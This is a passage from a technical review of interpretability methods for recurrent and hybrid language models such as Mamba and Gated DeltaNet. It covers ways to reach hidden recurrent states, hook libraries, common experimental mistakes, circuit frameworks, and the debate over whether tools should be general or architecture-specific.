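State patching, state steering and state transplants all need the recurrent state at a chosen token, but the fast code for recurrent models doesn't return it. Researchers can get it by running the recurrence one token at a time, stopping the model partway through the text, rebuilding the state from values that are easier to record, or modifying the fast code. All of these require time, memory or programming effort, and some common mistakes give plausible but wrong results.

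### Why hooks miss the state

Interpretability libraries use hooks, which are points in a model's code where an experimenter can record or replace a value. A hook can reach any value that passes from one operation to the next. Fast implementations of recurrent layers leave few such points because they run the whole recurrence in one fused kernel, a GPU program that combines many operations. The kernel loads the layer's gates and its writes to the state, keeps the state in a small, fast memory on the chip, and sends only the outputs back to main memory. Ordinary hooks can therefore record what enters and leaves the layer, but not the state $S_t$.

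Fast attention kernels hide the attention weights in the same way, but a library can recompute them from the queries and keys. Recomputing a recurrent state takes more work because the state depends on every earlier write and decay.

Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet usually process the text in chunks, and most of their states never exist at all. If $S_c$ is the state at the end of the previous chunk, Mamba-2's output at token $t$ is

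$$o_t=\Big(\prod_{r=c+1}^{t}\alpha_r\Big)S_c^\top q_t+\sum_{s=c+1}^{t}M_{t,s}\,v_s .$$

The first term uses the state carried over from earlier chunks, and the second applies the implicit attention matrix within the current chunk. With chunks of 64 tokens, the kernel computes the states after tokens 64 and 128 but not the state after token 100.

### How much memory do the states need?

Each channel's state in the 370-million-parameter Mamba-1 has 16 entries, according to Phylliida, in *Mamba Lens*. With 48 layers of 2,048 channels and 4 bytes per number, storing every state for a text of 1,024 tokens takes

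$$48\times2{,}048\times16\times1{,}024\times4\ \text{bytes}\approx6.4\ \text{GB}.$$

The model's weights take about 1.5 GB at the same precision, and the residual vectors entering all 48 layers take 0.2 GB. The decay factors $\bar A_t$ and write coefficients $\bar B_t$ are each as large as the states, so recording both along with the states takes 19.3 GB.

For the small hybrid Qwen3.5-0.8B, storing the states alone also takes 19.3 GB for 1,024 tokens. The model has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers with 16 heads each, and each head has a 128-by-128 state matrix.

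Few experiments need every layer's state at every token. In the Mamba model, one layer's states for the whole text take 134 MB, and all the layers' states after a single token take 6.3 MB.

### Four ways to reach the state

The simplest method replaces the kernel with a loop that updates the state one token at a time, with a hook after each update where the experimenter can read or change the state. The loop is slow, because a 1,024-token text requires 49,152 successive updates across the model's 48 layers. Patching experiments take even longer, because each combination of layer and token needs its own forward pass, which means 960 passes for a 20-token prompt.

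A second method uses the cache that models keep for generating text. In a copy of the Qwen3-Next code on GitCode, the cache holds the recurrent states and the convolutions' records of recent tokens, alongside the attention layers' keys and values. An experimenter can feed in one token at a time and read the cache after each. A faster way is to process the text up to a chosen token in one pass, edit the cache, and process the rest in a second pass, but this gives the state at only one point.

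An edit to the cache after token $t$ takes effect one token later than an edit to the state inside Phylliida's loop. The loop's hook comes before the layer reads the state, so an edit at token $t$ also changes the output at token $t$. The cache only becomes available after the model has computed that output. To change the prediction at the final token of a prompt, the experimenter therefore has to edit the cache one token earlier.

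The third method records the gates and writes during an ordinary run and replays the recurrence afterwards. For each token in a layer of the Mamba model, it stores 2,048 step sizes, 2,048 inputs and the 16 numbers in $B_t$, about an eighth as many numbers as the 32,768 in the layer's state. The reduction is larger in Gated DeltaNet, where it stores a key, a value and two gates, a total of 258 numbers per head, compared with 16,384 for the state.

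An experimenter could also use a replay of the recurrence to reproduce the effect of editing a state, with a hook on the recurrence's output but none on the state. For an addition to a Gated DeltaNet state, the earlier equation gives the resulting difference $\delta S_t$ at each later token using only the recorded keys and gates. Reading $\delta S_t$ with the query gives the change in the recurrence's output, $\delta o_t=\delta S_t^\top q_t$. Adding $\delta o_t$ to that output at each later token has the same effect on the rest of the model as editing the state directly.

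The last option is to modify the kernel so that it saves the states at chosen tokens. This could keep most of the kernel's speed, but it requires GPU programming, and the new kernel needs testing against a slower version. In a chunked kernel, it is easier to return the states at chunk boundaries, because states inside a chunk require extra computation.

### MambaLens

Phylliida's library MambaLens uses the step-by-step loop. It adapts TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, to Mamba-1. The table lists its main hooks, with sizes for the 370-million-parameter model. The last column shows whether each hook still works when the user turns on the fused kernel for the SSM.

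| Hook | What it records | Numbers per token and layer | Works with the fused SSM kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hook_layer_input` | Residual vector entering the layer | 1,024 | Yes |
| `hook_in_proj` | Input to the convolution | 2,048 | Yes |
| `hook_conv` | Output of the convolution | 2,048 | Yes |
| `hook_ssm_input` | Input to the SSM | 2,048 | Yes |
| `hook_delta` | Step size $\Delta_t$ | 2,048 | No |
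| `hook_B`, `hook_C` | Write and read directions | 16 each | Yes |
| `hook_A_bar`, `hook_B_bar` | Decay factors and write coefficients | 32,768 each | No |
| `hook_h.{position}` | State after the token at that position | 32,768 | No |
| `hook_skip` | Output gate before its nonlinearity | 2,048 | Yes |
| `hook_out_proj` | The layer's output | 1,024 | Yes |

A separate option speeds up the convolution but disables `hook_conv`, because that kernel combines the convolution with the nonlinearity after it.

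The fused SSM kernel does not expose the step size, but `hook_delta_2` still records its value before the softplus. That value, the SSM input, $B_t$ and the constant matrix $A$ are enough to recompute the recurrence. A user can therefore run the model quickly with the fused kernel and reconstruct one layer's states afterwards.

The number of state hooks depends on the length of the text, so MambaLens creates new ones for each input. It also splits some of Mamba's combined weight matrices, which lets the user patch the SSM's input without changing the output gate. In their study of the indirect object circuit, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used `hook_in_proj` to block information between tokens, `hook_ssm_input` to swap names and `hook_h` to patch the state.

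### Support in other libraries

TransformerLens now supports Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 itself, though its documentation labels this support experimental. Since version 3.0, it has wrapped Hugging Face's model code instead of rewriting each architecture. Its Mamba outputs match Hugging Face's exactly. The hooks cover the projections, the convolution and, for Mamba-2, the normalisation after the recurrence. According to the documentation of its *generalized_components* package, TransformerLens runs Hugging Face's `slow_forward` function for Mamba-1 and `torch_forward` for Mamba-2, but neither wrapper has a hook for the state.

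The Mamba code has 81 tests of its own but is outside the library's main benchmark suite, which assumes a transformer's structure. The maintainers plan to revisit this if hybrids such as Jamba or Falcon-H1 become a priority.

TransformerLens also has adapters for the hybrids Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5. For their Gated DeltaNet layers, the *gated_delta_net* module provides hooks for the queries, keys and values before and after the convolution, the write strength $\beta_t$, the logarithm of the forget gate, and the recurrence's output. The module has no hook for $S_t$ either, but users can rebuild it from these values. Rebuilding it requires normalising the keys to length one, because they are recorded before that step, and repeating them where several value heads share a key.

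The Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet wrappers can also compute an implicit attention matrix, but the two functions are not equally reliable. The Mamba-2 function, in the *ssm2_mixer* module, has an option to include the step size. With this option on, users can check the matrix by multiplying it by the SSM's inputs and adding the layer's direct connection, which should reproduce the SSM's output. The documentation recommends limiting the function to texts of about 2,000 tokens, because the resources it needs grow with the square of the length.

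The documented formula for Gated DeltaNet has a more serious problem:

$$M_{t,s}=(q_t^\top k_s)\,\beta_s\prod_{r=s+1}^{t}\alpha_r .$$

The formula omits the delta rule's erasing term. In the earlier example where the query was orthogonal to the first key, it gives the first token a weight of 0 instead of $-0.48$. The documentation describes the matrix as approximate because it uses queries and keys from before normalisation, but does not mention the missing term. Users can measure the error by multiplying the matrix by the recorded values and comparing the result with the recurrence's recorded output.

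RWKV has less support. TransformerLens lists no components specific to RWKV. The Rust library candle-mi adds RWKV hook names to those of TransformerLens, according to its *Hook Point Reference and Intervention Walkthrough*. NNsight, a library for reading and changing values inside PyTorch models, does not depend on a particular architecture. On Mamba it can reach the projections and layer outputs, but not a state that exists only inside a fused kernel. To patch that state with NNsight, an experimenter needs a version of the model that computes it in ordinary PyTorch code.

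Two newer packages are designed for recurrent and hybrid models, but neither fills the gap yet. recurrentlens is meant to treat the recurrent state as a central object, but by default it trains its SAEs on the output of a layer's final projection. hybridlens lists functions for loading a hybrid model and recording its activations, but in its preliminary release they only return a "not implemented" error.

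### Mistakes to check for

The most basic risk is that a state changes after the experimenter saves it. Many implementations overwrite the cache at each token. NVIDIA's *Causal Conv1d* and Modular's *gated delta conv1d* both document this for the convolution's record. Qwen3.5's Gated DeltaNet code does the same to the state, so Young copied the whole cache before each condition. Without a copy, the "clean" state may include information from later tokens, or one condition may start from another's edited state. Experimenters can check for this by running the unmodified condition first and last and confirming that the outputs are identical.

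Editing the residual stream carries a similar risk. In MambaLens, an edit at `hook_resid_pre` stays in the stream and reaches every later layer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso wanted to change the input to only one layer, so they used `hook_layer_input`, which works on a copy. A user can confirm the difference by checking whether the residual vector after the layer changed by more than the layer's output did.

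The convolution's record can also undermine a state transplant. If a layer's convolution covers four tokens and the experimenter moves only the recurrent state, the next three tokens' writes still mix in content from the recipient prompt. Some experimenters deliberately leave the recipient's record in place, but they still need to know how much it affects the result. They can test this by copying the entire cache, including any attention keys and values, from a donor prompt of the same length and continuing both runs with the same tokens. The two runs' predictions should match. Repeating the test without copying the convolution's record shows how much the record contributes.

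The model may also ignore a restored state, as Afendulev and colleagues warned. A correction to Hugging Face's code, displayed on SemanticDiff, describes this bug in Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next, and a similar one in Olmo Hybrid. When the model received several tokens after the cache had been filled, the Gated DeltaNet layers started again from an empty state and replaced the convolution's record with zeros. Researchers can detect the problem by processing a text in one pass, then in two, and comparing the predictions. If the model is using the cached state, replacing that state with large random numbers should also change the output considerably.

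Hooks can also stop running during generation. TransformerLens's Gated DeltaNet wrapper then runs only the hooks on the layer's input and output. For Mamba, Hugging Face's code bypasses the convolution module after the prompt, so the hook there stops recording. The documentation of the *depthwise_conv1d* module suggests computing the missing values from the cached record and the convolution's weights, or running the model one token at a time without the generation function. Counting how often each hook runs shows whether any were skipped.

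A loop and a kernel may give slightly different numbers for the same text because they add values in a different order or round them at different points. The *mamba mixer* in vLLM, a library for serving language models, even uses separate kernels for the prompt and the generated tokens. Experimenters should run the clean and patched conditions with the same code. They should also run an unmodified prompt through both the loop and the kernel, and check that the scores differ by much less than the effect they want to measure. Patching a state with its own saved value should change nothing.

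Rounding is especially risky when an experimenter rebuilds states from recorded gates. In bfloat16, a common low-precision format, a forget gate of 0.999 rounds to 1. Over 1,000 tokens, the true gates would reduce a write to 37 per cent of its strength, but the rounded gates would leave it unchanged. Recording the logarithm of the gate, as TransformerLens does for Gated DeltaNet, largely avoids this problem because bfloat16 can represent −0.001 to within a fraction of a per cent. The experimenter should still add the logarithms at higher precision and compare the rebuilt layer's output with the recorded output.

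## Is there a mathematical framework for circuits in recurrent models?

Only a partial framework exists. In small transformers without MLPs, researchers can write the output as a sum over the paths that information takes through the layers. The same expansion works for a simplified recurrent model if its gates stay fixed. In full Mamba and Gated DeltaNet layers, the gates and the convolution combine the paths in ways that a simple sum cannot describe. Other mathematical approaches explain parts of the problem, such as how stored items interfere with each other, but mostly in models far smaller than a language model.

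### The path expansion for transformers

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. They also left out biases and normalisation. Apart from the attention weights, everything that remains is linear, so the layers can be multiplied out. Let $x_s$ be a vector with a 1 in the place of token $s$ in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. The scores for the next token in a one-layer model are

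$$\text{scores}_t = W_UW_E\,x_t+\sum_h\sum_{s\le t}A^h_{t,s}\;W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\,x_s .$$

$W_E$ turns tokens into vectors, $W_U$ turns vectors into scores (multiplying from the left here), and $A^h_{t,s}$ is the attention weight of head $h$. The first term is the direct path from the current token to the prediction, and it can only represent which tokens tend to follow each other, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term is a path through one head.

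Two large matrices describe each head, and both can be computed from the weights without running the model:

- The query-key (QK) matrix, $W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_KW_E$, determines where the head looks.
- The output-value (OV) matrix, $W_UW_{OV}W_E$, determines what the head's output does to the scores once it has looked there.

By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly copied tokens. The matrices also predict mistakes. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its OV matrix does not depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at". But an expanded OV matrix for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries, so even this one-layer model is hard to summarise.

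Researchers still use the method. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) expands a small transformer into 15 connections and reports strong evidence that a sparse circuit governs each of the model's four phases.

### One recurrent layer

Suppose Mamba-2's recurrence replaces the attention heads, without the convolution, output gate or normalisation. The implicit attention matrix $M$ then takes the place of $A$:

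$$\text{scores}_t = W_UW_E\,x_t+\sum_h\sum_{s\le t}M^h_{t,s}\;W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\,x_s,$$

$$M^h_{t,s}=\big(x_t^\top W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_KW_E\,x_s\big)\prod_{r=s+1}^{t}\alpha^h_r .$$

The direct path and the OV matrix are unchanged. The QK matrix now gives the match between two tokens directly, without a softmax that normalizes over all the earlier tokens.

The new part is the product of decays. In this one-layer model, $\alpha_r$ depends only on token $r$, so a list with one number per vocabulary token fully describes how a head's writes decay. If a full stop has a decay of 0.5 and every other token has 0.99, a write keeps 41 per cent of its strength after 20 ordinary tokens and one full stop. The step size also scales each write, but the OV matrix can absorb that factor, so the framework is complete for this stripped-down model.

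Dao and Gu treat the decays as a mask that multiplies the table of query-key matches. They prove that a recurrence with a single decay per head and attention with such a mask compute the same function in different orders. In their view, the mask replaces position embeddings with something that depends on the text.

The size of the state also limits the matrix $M$. Any block of $M$ whose rows are later tokens and whose columns are earlier ones has rank at most $N$, the number of key dimensions. Suppose 32 later tokens must each retrieve a different one of 32 earlier tokens and nothing else. That block would need rank 32, so a head with $N=16$ cannot do this exactly. Softmax attention does not have this limit, because the softmax can turn a low-rank matrix of scores into a full-rank matrix of weights.

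### Two recurrent layers

With all gates fixed, a second layer adds paths that pass through one head in each layer:

$$\sum_{h_1,h_2}\sum_{s\le t}\big(M^{h_2}M^{h_1}\big)_{t,s}\;W_UW^{h_2}_{OV}W^{h_1}_{OV}W_E\,x_s .$$

Elhage and colleagues call the transformer version of such a pair a virtual attention head. The first layer can also affect the second layer's queries and keys.

| Transformer | Recurrent model with fixed gates |
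|---|---|
| Direct path from token to prediction | Same |
| QK matrix followed by a softmax | QK matrix multiplied by the decays |
| OV matrix | Same, if there is no output gate |
| Virtual head with weights $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ | Virtual head with weights $M^{h_2}M^{h_1}$ |
| First layer changes the second layer's queries and keys | Same |
| No counterpart | First layer changes the second layer's gates |

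Elhage and colleagues set virtual heads aside because these had little effect on the loss in their two-layer transformer. Ignoring them is riskier in a recurrent model. Each token's attention weights sum to one, and so do the weights of a virtual head, but recurrent weights don't have to. Suppose both layers have a constant decay of 0.9 and every match equals 1. A token's weight ten tokens later is $0.9^{10}=0.35$ in either layer. A path through both layers can switch layers at any of 11 positions, so the total weight of all 11 paths is $11\times0.35=3.8$. The trained projections might shrink this contribution, but an experimenter would have to measure it.

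### Where the expansion breaks down

In a model with input-dependent gates, the second layer's gates depend on what the first layer has written to the residual stream. The first layer can therefore change how long the second layer retains information, which an expansion with fixed gates leaves out. The gate's input can still be expanded into paths, much as Elhage and colleagues expand the second layer's attention scores before the softmax. But the input then passes through a softplus and an exponential, so the effects of different paths on the gate are not additive.

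**The output gate.** In an attention-only transformer, two tokens that give the same weight to an earlier token receive the same content from it. With an output gate, the content can differ. If the gate is held fixed at its value for token $t$, the OV matrix becomes $W_UW_OG_tW_VW_E$, where $G_t$ is diagonal and depends on $t$, so each destination token has its own OV matrix. This could let a single head promote "keep … in mind" without promoting "keep … at mind". The gate also makes the model harder to describe, because the gate and the recurrence read the same residual stream and their outputs are multiplied. If both were linear and 10 paths led into each, the product would contain 100 terms.

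Mamba's convolution mixes each token with the three before it in both the keys and the queries, so a single QK matrix becomes 16 matrices, one for every pair of offsets. Some of these compare the current token with a token shortly before the source, as induction requires. Mamba can therefore perform induction with one layer, while attention-only transformers need two. The split into 16 matrices is exact only without the nonlinearity that follows the convolution.

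The delta rule multiplies the state by matrices, so the order of the multiplications matters, unlike in Mamba-2, where each decay is a number. For example, suppose a first token writes under the key $(0,1)$, and two more tokens follow with keys $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0.6,0.8)$, with no decay and $\beta=1$. A fourth token then reads with the query $(0.6,0.8)$ and erases nothing. The first token's weight in that read is 0 if $a$ comes before $b$ and 0.288 if $b$ comes before $a$.

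Multiplying out the erasing terms shows where the difference comes from:

$$M_{t,s}=q_t^\top k_s-\sum_{r}\beta_r\,(q_t^\top k_r)(k_r^\top k_s)+\sum_{r>r'}\beta_r\beta_{r'}\,(q_t^\top k_r)(k_r^\top k_{r'})(k_{r'}^\top k_s)-\dots$$

Each term is a chain of matching keys running backwards through the text. In the example, the first two parts of the formula cancel in either order. The chain from the query through $a$ and $b$ to the first key contributes $0.6\times0.6\times0.8=0.288$, but it exists only if $a$ comes after $b$. With 20 tokens in between, there are more than a million possible chains. The logit formula in *WriteSAE* avoids this problem by assuming that later keys are nearly orthogonal to the one written, which leaves only the first term. Whether a path expansion of Gated DeltaNet is practical depends on how often this assumption holds in trained models.

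### Interference in a fixed-size state

The expansion also shows what happens when keys match imperfectly. If a state stores $n$ pairs without decay under keys of length one, reading with key $k_i$ returns

$$v_i+\sum_{j\ne i}(k_j^\top k_i)\,v_j .$$

For random keys in $d$ dimensions, the average squared match is $1/d$. If the values are also random and equal in length, the unwanted part is about $\sqrt{(n-1)/d}$ times as long as the wanted value. With 17 pairs and 64 dimensions, it is about half as long.

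In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, an unreviewed preprint, Boesch and Wee (2026) tested which parts of a recurrent layer help with recall. They gave one-layer models a state of 1,024 numbers and tested them on storing 32 key-value pairs. A model that ignored the keys and guessed a value from the list would score about 0.07.

| Recurrence | Accuracy without a convolution | Accuracy with a convolution |
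|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.518 | 0.983 |
| RWKV-7 | 0.653 | 0.992 |
| RWKV-7 without its erasing term | 0.390 | 0.958 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.151 | 0.592 |

The convolution made the largest difference, and once it was present the erasing term hardly mattered. Many comparisons between recurrences may therefore have measured whether the models had a convolution. The size of the effect depends on training. With a higher learning rate, Gated DeltaNet reached 0.870 without the convolution and 0.999 with it, while Mamba-2 without the convolution never exceeded 0.172.

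Accuracy fell gradually as the number of pairs grew, as the interference formula suggests. In a second task, however, two-layer models had to remember only 4 pairs, followed by distracting tokens. All three families of recurrence scored at chance at text lengths of 64, 128 and 256 tokens, while attention scored 1.000. A full state doesn't explain this well, since the models could store many more pairs, and neither does gradual decay, since they did no better on short texts.

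Boesch and Wee argue that the distractors overwrite the pairs because the models never learn to ignore the distractors. When they varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, the same architecture solved the task in 7 of 10 runs. With a fixed distance, it solved the task in only 1 of 10, even though they trained it on more answers per text. At 512 tokens, a schedule that increased the distance only while the model stayed accurate worked in all 6 runs, whereas one that increased it at set times failed in all 6.

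A retrieval failure therefore does not show that the state is too small. The evidence that overwriting causes the failure is indirect, because it comes from training outcomes rather than the contents of the state. Boesch and Wee report similar training effects in language models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters that they converted from attention to recurrence. But every converted model that solved the task on its training tokens scored at chance on other tokens.

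### States with a built-in meaning

Another approach is to design a state whose numbers have a known meaning. In HiPPO, a method that influenced the state-space models before Mamba, the state holds the coefficients of polynomials that approximate the recent past. If $f(t-\tau)$ is the input $\tau$ seconds ago,

$$f(t-\tau)\approx\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}s_n(t)\,P_n(\tau),\qquad \frac{d\mathbf{s}}{dt}=A\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{b}f(t).$$

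The polynomials $P_n$ are known, so anyone can reconstruct the remembered signal from the state. Later models used HiPPO mainly to initialise their weights, and training can change what the numbers in the state represent.

Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson (2026), in *HiPPO Zoo*, add abilities of modern recurrent models while keeping the known polynomials. One version multiplies the whole update by a learned importance score $g(t)$:

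$$\frac{d\mathbf{s}}{dt}=g(t)\,\big[A\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{b}f(t)\big].$$

This is equivalent to running the memory on a clock that speeds up for important inputs. Ten seconds of filler with a score of 0.1 age the memory by one second. Mamba's step size $\Delta_t$ plays a similar role, but each channel has its own.

On a copying task with filler tokens mixed in, the learned score rose at the tokens to be copied, and the model copied them correctly. Goffinet and colleagues could plot how much of the memory each part of the past occupied. Another version reads the state through a quadratic formula, whose coefficients show which pairs of past moments interact. The tasks are synthetic, and the method explains models built this way, not an already trained Mamba.

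### Fixed points and line attractors

Older recurrent networks update their state nonlinearly, $h_t=F(h_{t-1},x_t)$. To analyse one, researchers look for fixed points, which are states $h^*$ that satisfy $h^*=F(h^*,x^*)$ for a chosen constant input $x^*$. Near a fixed point, a small change to the state evolves almost linearly:

$$\delta h_t\approx J\,\delta h_{t-1},\qquad J=\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\Big|_{h^*,\,x^*}.$$

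The eigenvalues of $J$ show how long the network retains information. A change along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5 shrinks to about 6 per cent of its original size after four steps, while a change along a direction with an eigenvalue of 1 persists.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied this method to networks that classify text as positive or negative. The fixed points lay approximately along a line, and the network's position on the line works as a running score that words push up or down. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) confirms the pattern in a GRU trained on artificial reviews, where "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The GRU had one eigenvalue close to 1 for the running score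 and decaying modes for the two modifiers. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), the line generalises for $N$ classes to a shape with $N-1$ dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes.

A linear recurrent layer's eigenvalues follow directly from its update rule, so no search is necessary. For a given input, Mamba-2's only eigenvalue is the forget gate $\alpha$. Gated DeltaNet's eigenvalues are $\alpha(1-\beta)$ along the current key and $\alpha$ in every other direction. A running sentiment score would need only a head with $\alpha$ near 1 and words that add positive or negative amounts to its state.

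Fixed-point analysis is difficult to apply to a language model because the gates change at every token, so the eigenvalues at one token give little information about a whole passage. The interesting nonlinear behaviour also arises between layers. Qwen3.5-0.8B has about 4.7 million numbers in its recurrent states, and there is no single task that researchers could use to identify the few that matter. Fixed-point analysis might still be useful for a narrow behaviour once a researcher has found the heads responsible.

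### Small networks that researchers have reverse-engineered

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (Rangamani, 2025) studies a one-layer recurrent network whose state consists of 256 numbers. The network takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and returns the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by 113. After training on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, it could solve the rest.

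The network uses a method that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had found in a one-layer transformer. It represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies $\omega$ and combines them:

$$\cos\omega(a+b)=\cos\omega a\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\sin\omega b .$$

The same six frequencies dominated the embeddings, the states and the output weights. Removing any one of them from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4 per cent or higher. Removing three lowered it to 87.3 per cent, removing four to 28.3 per cent, and removing all six to chance.

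Rangamani calls this a complete description of how the network solves the task, but the analysis shows only that the final state contains $\cos\omega(a+b)$, not how the network multiplies a function of $a$ by a function of $b$. A linear state with fixed gates could only add the two, so the nonlinearity must be involved. A layer like Mamba-2's could do the multiplication in one read. If $a$ supplies the key $(\cos\omega a,\sin\omega a)$ and $b$ supplies the query $(\cos\omega b,-\sin\omega b)$, their dot product is exactly $\cos\omega(a+b)$. The path expansion would make such a circuit visible in the QK matrix.

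Nobody seems to have looked for it in Mamba. *A short project on Mamba*, a blog post based on about 20 hours of work, trained a simplified Mamba on a related task, deciding whether the sum of two numbers, $a$ and $b$, is divisible by a prime. The model first memorised its training examples and later generalised, as transformers do on such tasks. During this change its gate activations became more alike across examples, but the post does not identify the algorithm the model learned. The task is also easier than modular addition, because the model only has to recognise whether $b$ is the one number that cancels $a$.

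The most complex of these networks plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Taufeeque and colleagues partly reverse-engineered a convolutional recurrent network trained on the game by reinforcement learning. They found that channels of its state represent planned moves in particular directions at each square, and that its convolution weights extend these plans from one square to the next. This is a recognisable form of search, far more complex than addition or counting. But the state is laid out like the board, so the researchers knew from the start which square each number belonged to. Researchers studying modular addition had a similar advantage, because the mathematics of the task gave them reason to look for sines and cosines. For language, researchers have no comparable guide to what a recurrent state should contain.

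## Should interpretability tools be specific to one architecture?

Researchers who want to examine recurrent and hybrid models can improve tools that run on any architecture, build tools for one kind of recurrence, or help design models that are easier to interpret. General tools are the better starting point because they take little work to reuse. But they need reliable access to the recurrent state, which seems to carry some of the information that controls a hybrid's behaviour.

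### Three kinds of tool

Tools differ in how much they assume about the model:

- Input-output tools need only the text, the prediction and gradients.
- Residual-stream tools also need access to the residual stream.
- Mechanism tools need a particular way of moving information between tokens, such as attention, a convolution or a recurrent state.

| Kind of tool | Methods |
|---|---|
| Input-output | Gradient times input; integrated gradients; deletion tests |
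| Residual-stream | Logit lens and tuned lens; probes, SAEs, patching and steering vectors applied to the residual stream; removing or transplanting whole layers; ACDC and EAP between layers; ROME |
| Mechanism | Implicit attention matrices and LATIM; knockouts; MambaLRP and DeltaTrace; function vectors and head ablation; transcoders for Mamba blocks; path expansions; fixed-point analysis; probes, lenses, SAEs, patching and steering applied to the recurrent state; cache swaps; learned initial states and state offsets |

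The same procedure can appear in two rows because its requirements depend on its target. Researchers can train an SAE for the residual stream the same way on Llama, Mamba or Qwen3.5, but Young's WriteSAE needs a state that each token updates with an outer product. ROME is a borderline case because it needs only a matrix whose output reaches the residual stream, but researchers have to choose that matrix again for each block design.

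Mechanism tools also vary in how specialised they are. Researchers can probe, patch or swap any state they can read and replace. MambaLRP, DeltaTrace and implicit attention matrices depend on the layer's update equation, so researchers must rederive them for each new recurrence.

A tool that runs on every architecture may still work badly on some. Gradient times input runs on Mamba without changes, but in the deletion tests it did no better than random scores on four of the five datasets.

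### The case for general tools

Specialised tools have to change when architectures change. Mamba alone has had three versions since 2023, each with a different state-update rule. Wang and Reid had to adapt their state lens for Mamba-3 because its state coordinates rotate from token to token.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that most research has focused on just three families of models. It suggests that researchers may need to study more families and "try to identify universal approaches that can be applied to all of them". *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a "module-specific research focus hinders the generalization of interpretability methods". These are recommendations from surveys, not experimental results.

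*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* also distinguishes whether methods transfer between architectures from whether conclusions do. For example, activation patching might run on a new architecture and show that the model recalls facts quite differently from a transformer.

Sharma and colleagues give a qualified "yes" to the question of whether transformer methods carry over to Mamba. They speculate that "the autoregressive language modeling task itself induces a pattern of localized factual recall", so they expect future left-to-right models to recall facts at the subject's last token too.

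If this conjecture is right, researchers would know roughly where to look in a new model before developing new tools. But the evidence comes mainly from one Mamba model and one transformer. No part of the Mamba block behaved like a transformer's MLP, so the conjecture is more useful for finding where a model recalls facts than for explaining how it recalls them.

General tools also make it possible to compare models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, went further and carried tools from one model to another. They used 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gave 110 pairs of source and target. For each pair, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from one residual stream to the other. They then used the map to convert, for example, the source's refusal direction into the target's coordinates.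 Their measure of success was

$$R=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0},$$

where $E$ is the size of the effect with the carried direction, with the target's own direction, or with no intervention. If a model normally refuses no harmless requests, refuses 80 per cent with its own direction and 40 per cent with the carried one, then $R$ is 50 per cent.

The result depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map. The last two columns are for a direction that picks the correct answer from several candidates.

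| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Science questions (ARC) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts like those the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |

A linear map cannot carry a direction along which its training prompts never vary. Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score,

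$$c=\frac{\|\delta\,(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X\|}{\|\delta\|},$$

where $\delta$ is the source's direction, the rows of $X$ are the source's centred vectors for the training prompts, and $\lambda$ is the penalty used in fitting the map. Suppose that $\delta$ has equal parts along two axes. If the prompts vary strongly along one axis and not at all along the other, $c$ is about 0.71. Maps with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99 per cent of the refusal effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4 per cent.

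Despite the paper's title, all 11 models are transformers, and the experiments did not include SAE features or circuits. The closest evidence for recurrent models is the refusal direction that Bosco and Srinivasan transferred from Llama.

Carrying the refusal direction over to the target also saved little in practice. A direction built in the target from 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts recovered 97 per cent of the effect, compared with 103 per cent for one carried over using the same prompts. Carrying over the direction for science questions was more useful, since it replaced about 25 labelled questions.

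### The case for specific tools

General tools can mislead researchers about how a model works. Arora and colleagues warn that "architectures with similar accuracy may still have substantive differences". In Mamba, for example, researchers found the convolution's role in induction only by patching inside a layer.

Barez and colleagues warn that replacement models such as SAEs and transcoders may reproduce a model's output by a different algorithm. Finding no sign of deception in the replacement would therefore not rule it out in the original. This concern applies particularly to a transcoder for a Mamba block, because the transcoder never receives the block's recurrent state.

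Residual-stream tools can also miss information in the state. Wang and Reid call it "important to extend interpretability tools beyond the residual stream". They tested four Mamba models on six families of tasks. In every model, reading both the state and the residual stream recovered intermediate concepts better than reading the residual stream alone on at least five of the six families. Reading only the state beat reading only the residual stream on four to six families, depending on the model. These counts include any higher score, whether or not the difference was statistically significant.

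Layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream, so whatever a state contributes to an answer has to pass through that stream when the model uses it. A residual-stream tool is therefore most likely to miss information that the model has stored but not yet used. This limitation matters more for detecting a problem before it affects the output than for explaining an answer the model has already given.

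The state lens is also less specialised than it may seem, since it adapts a method designed for transformers. Paulo and colleagues found that the tools they tested "largely work 'out-of-the-box'" on recurrent models, but they did not test any circuit-discovery methods. They concluded that "future work should further explore the RNN state". None of these researchers argues for abandoning general tools.

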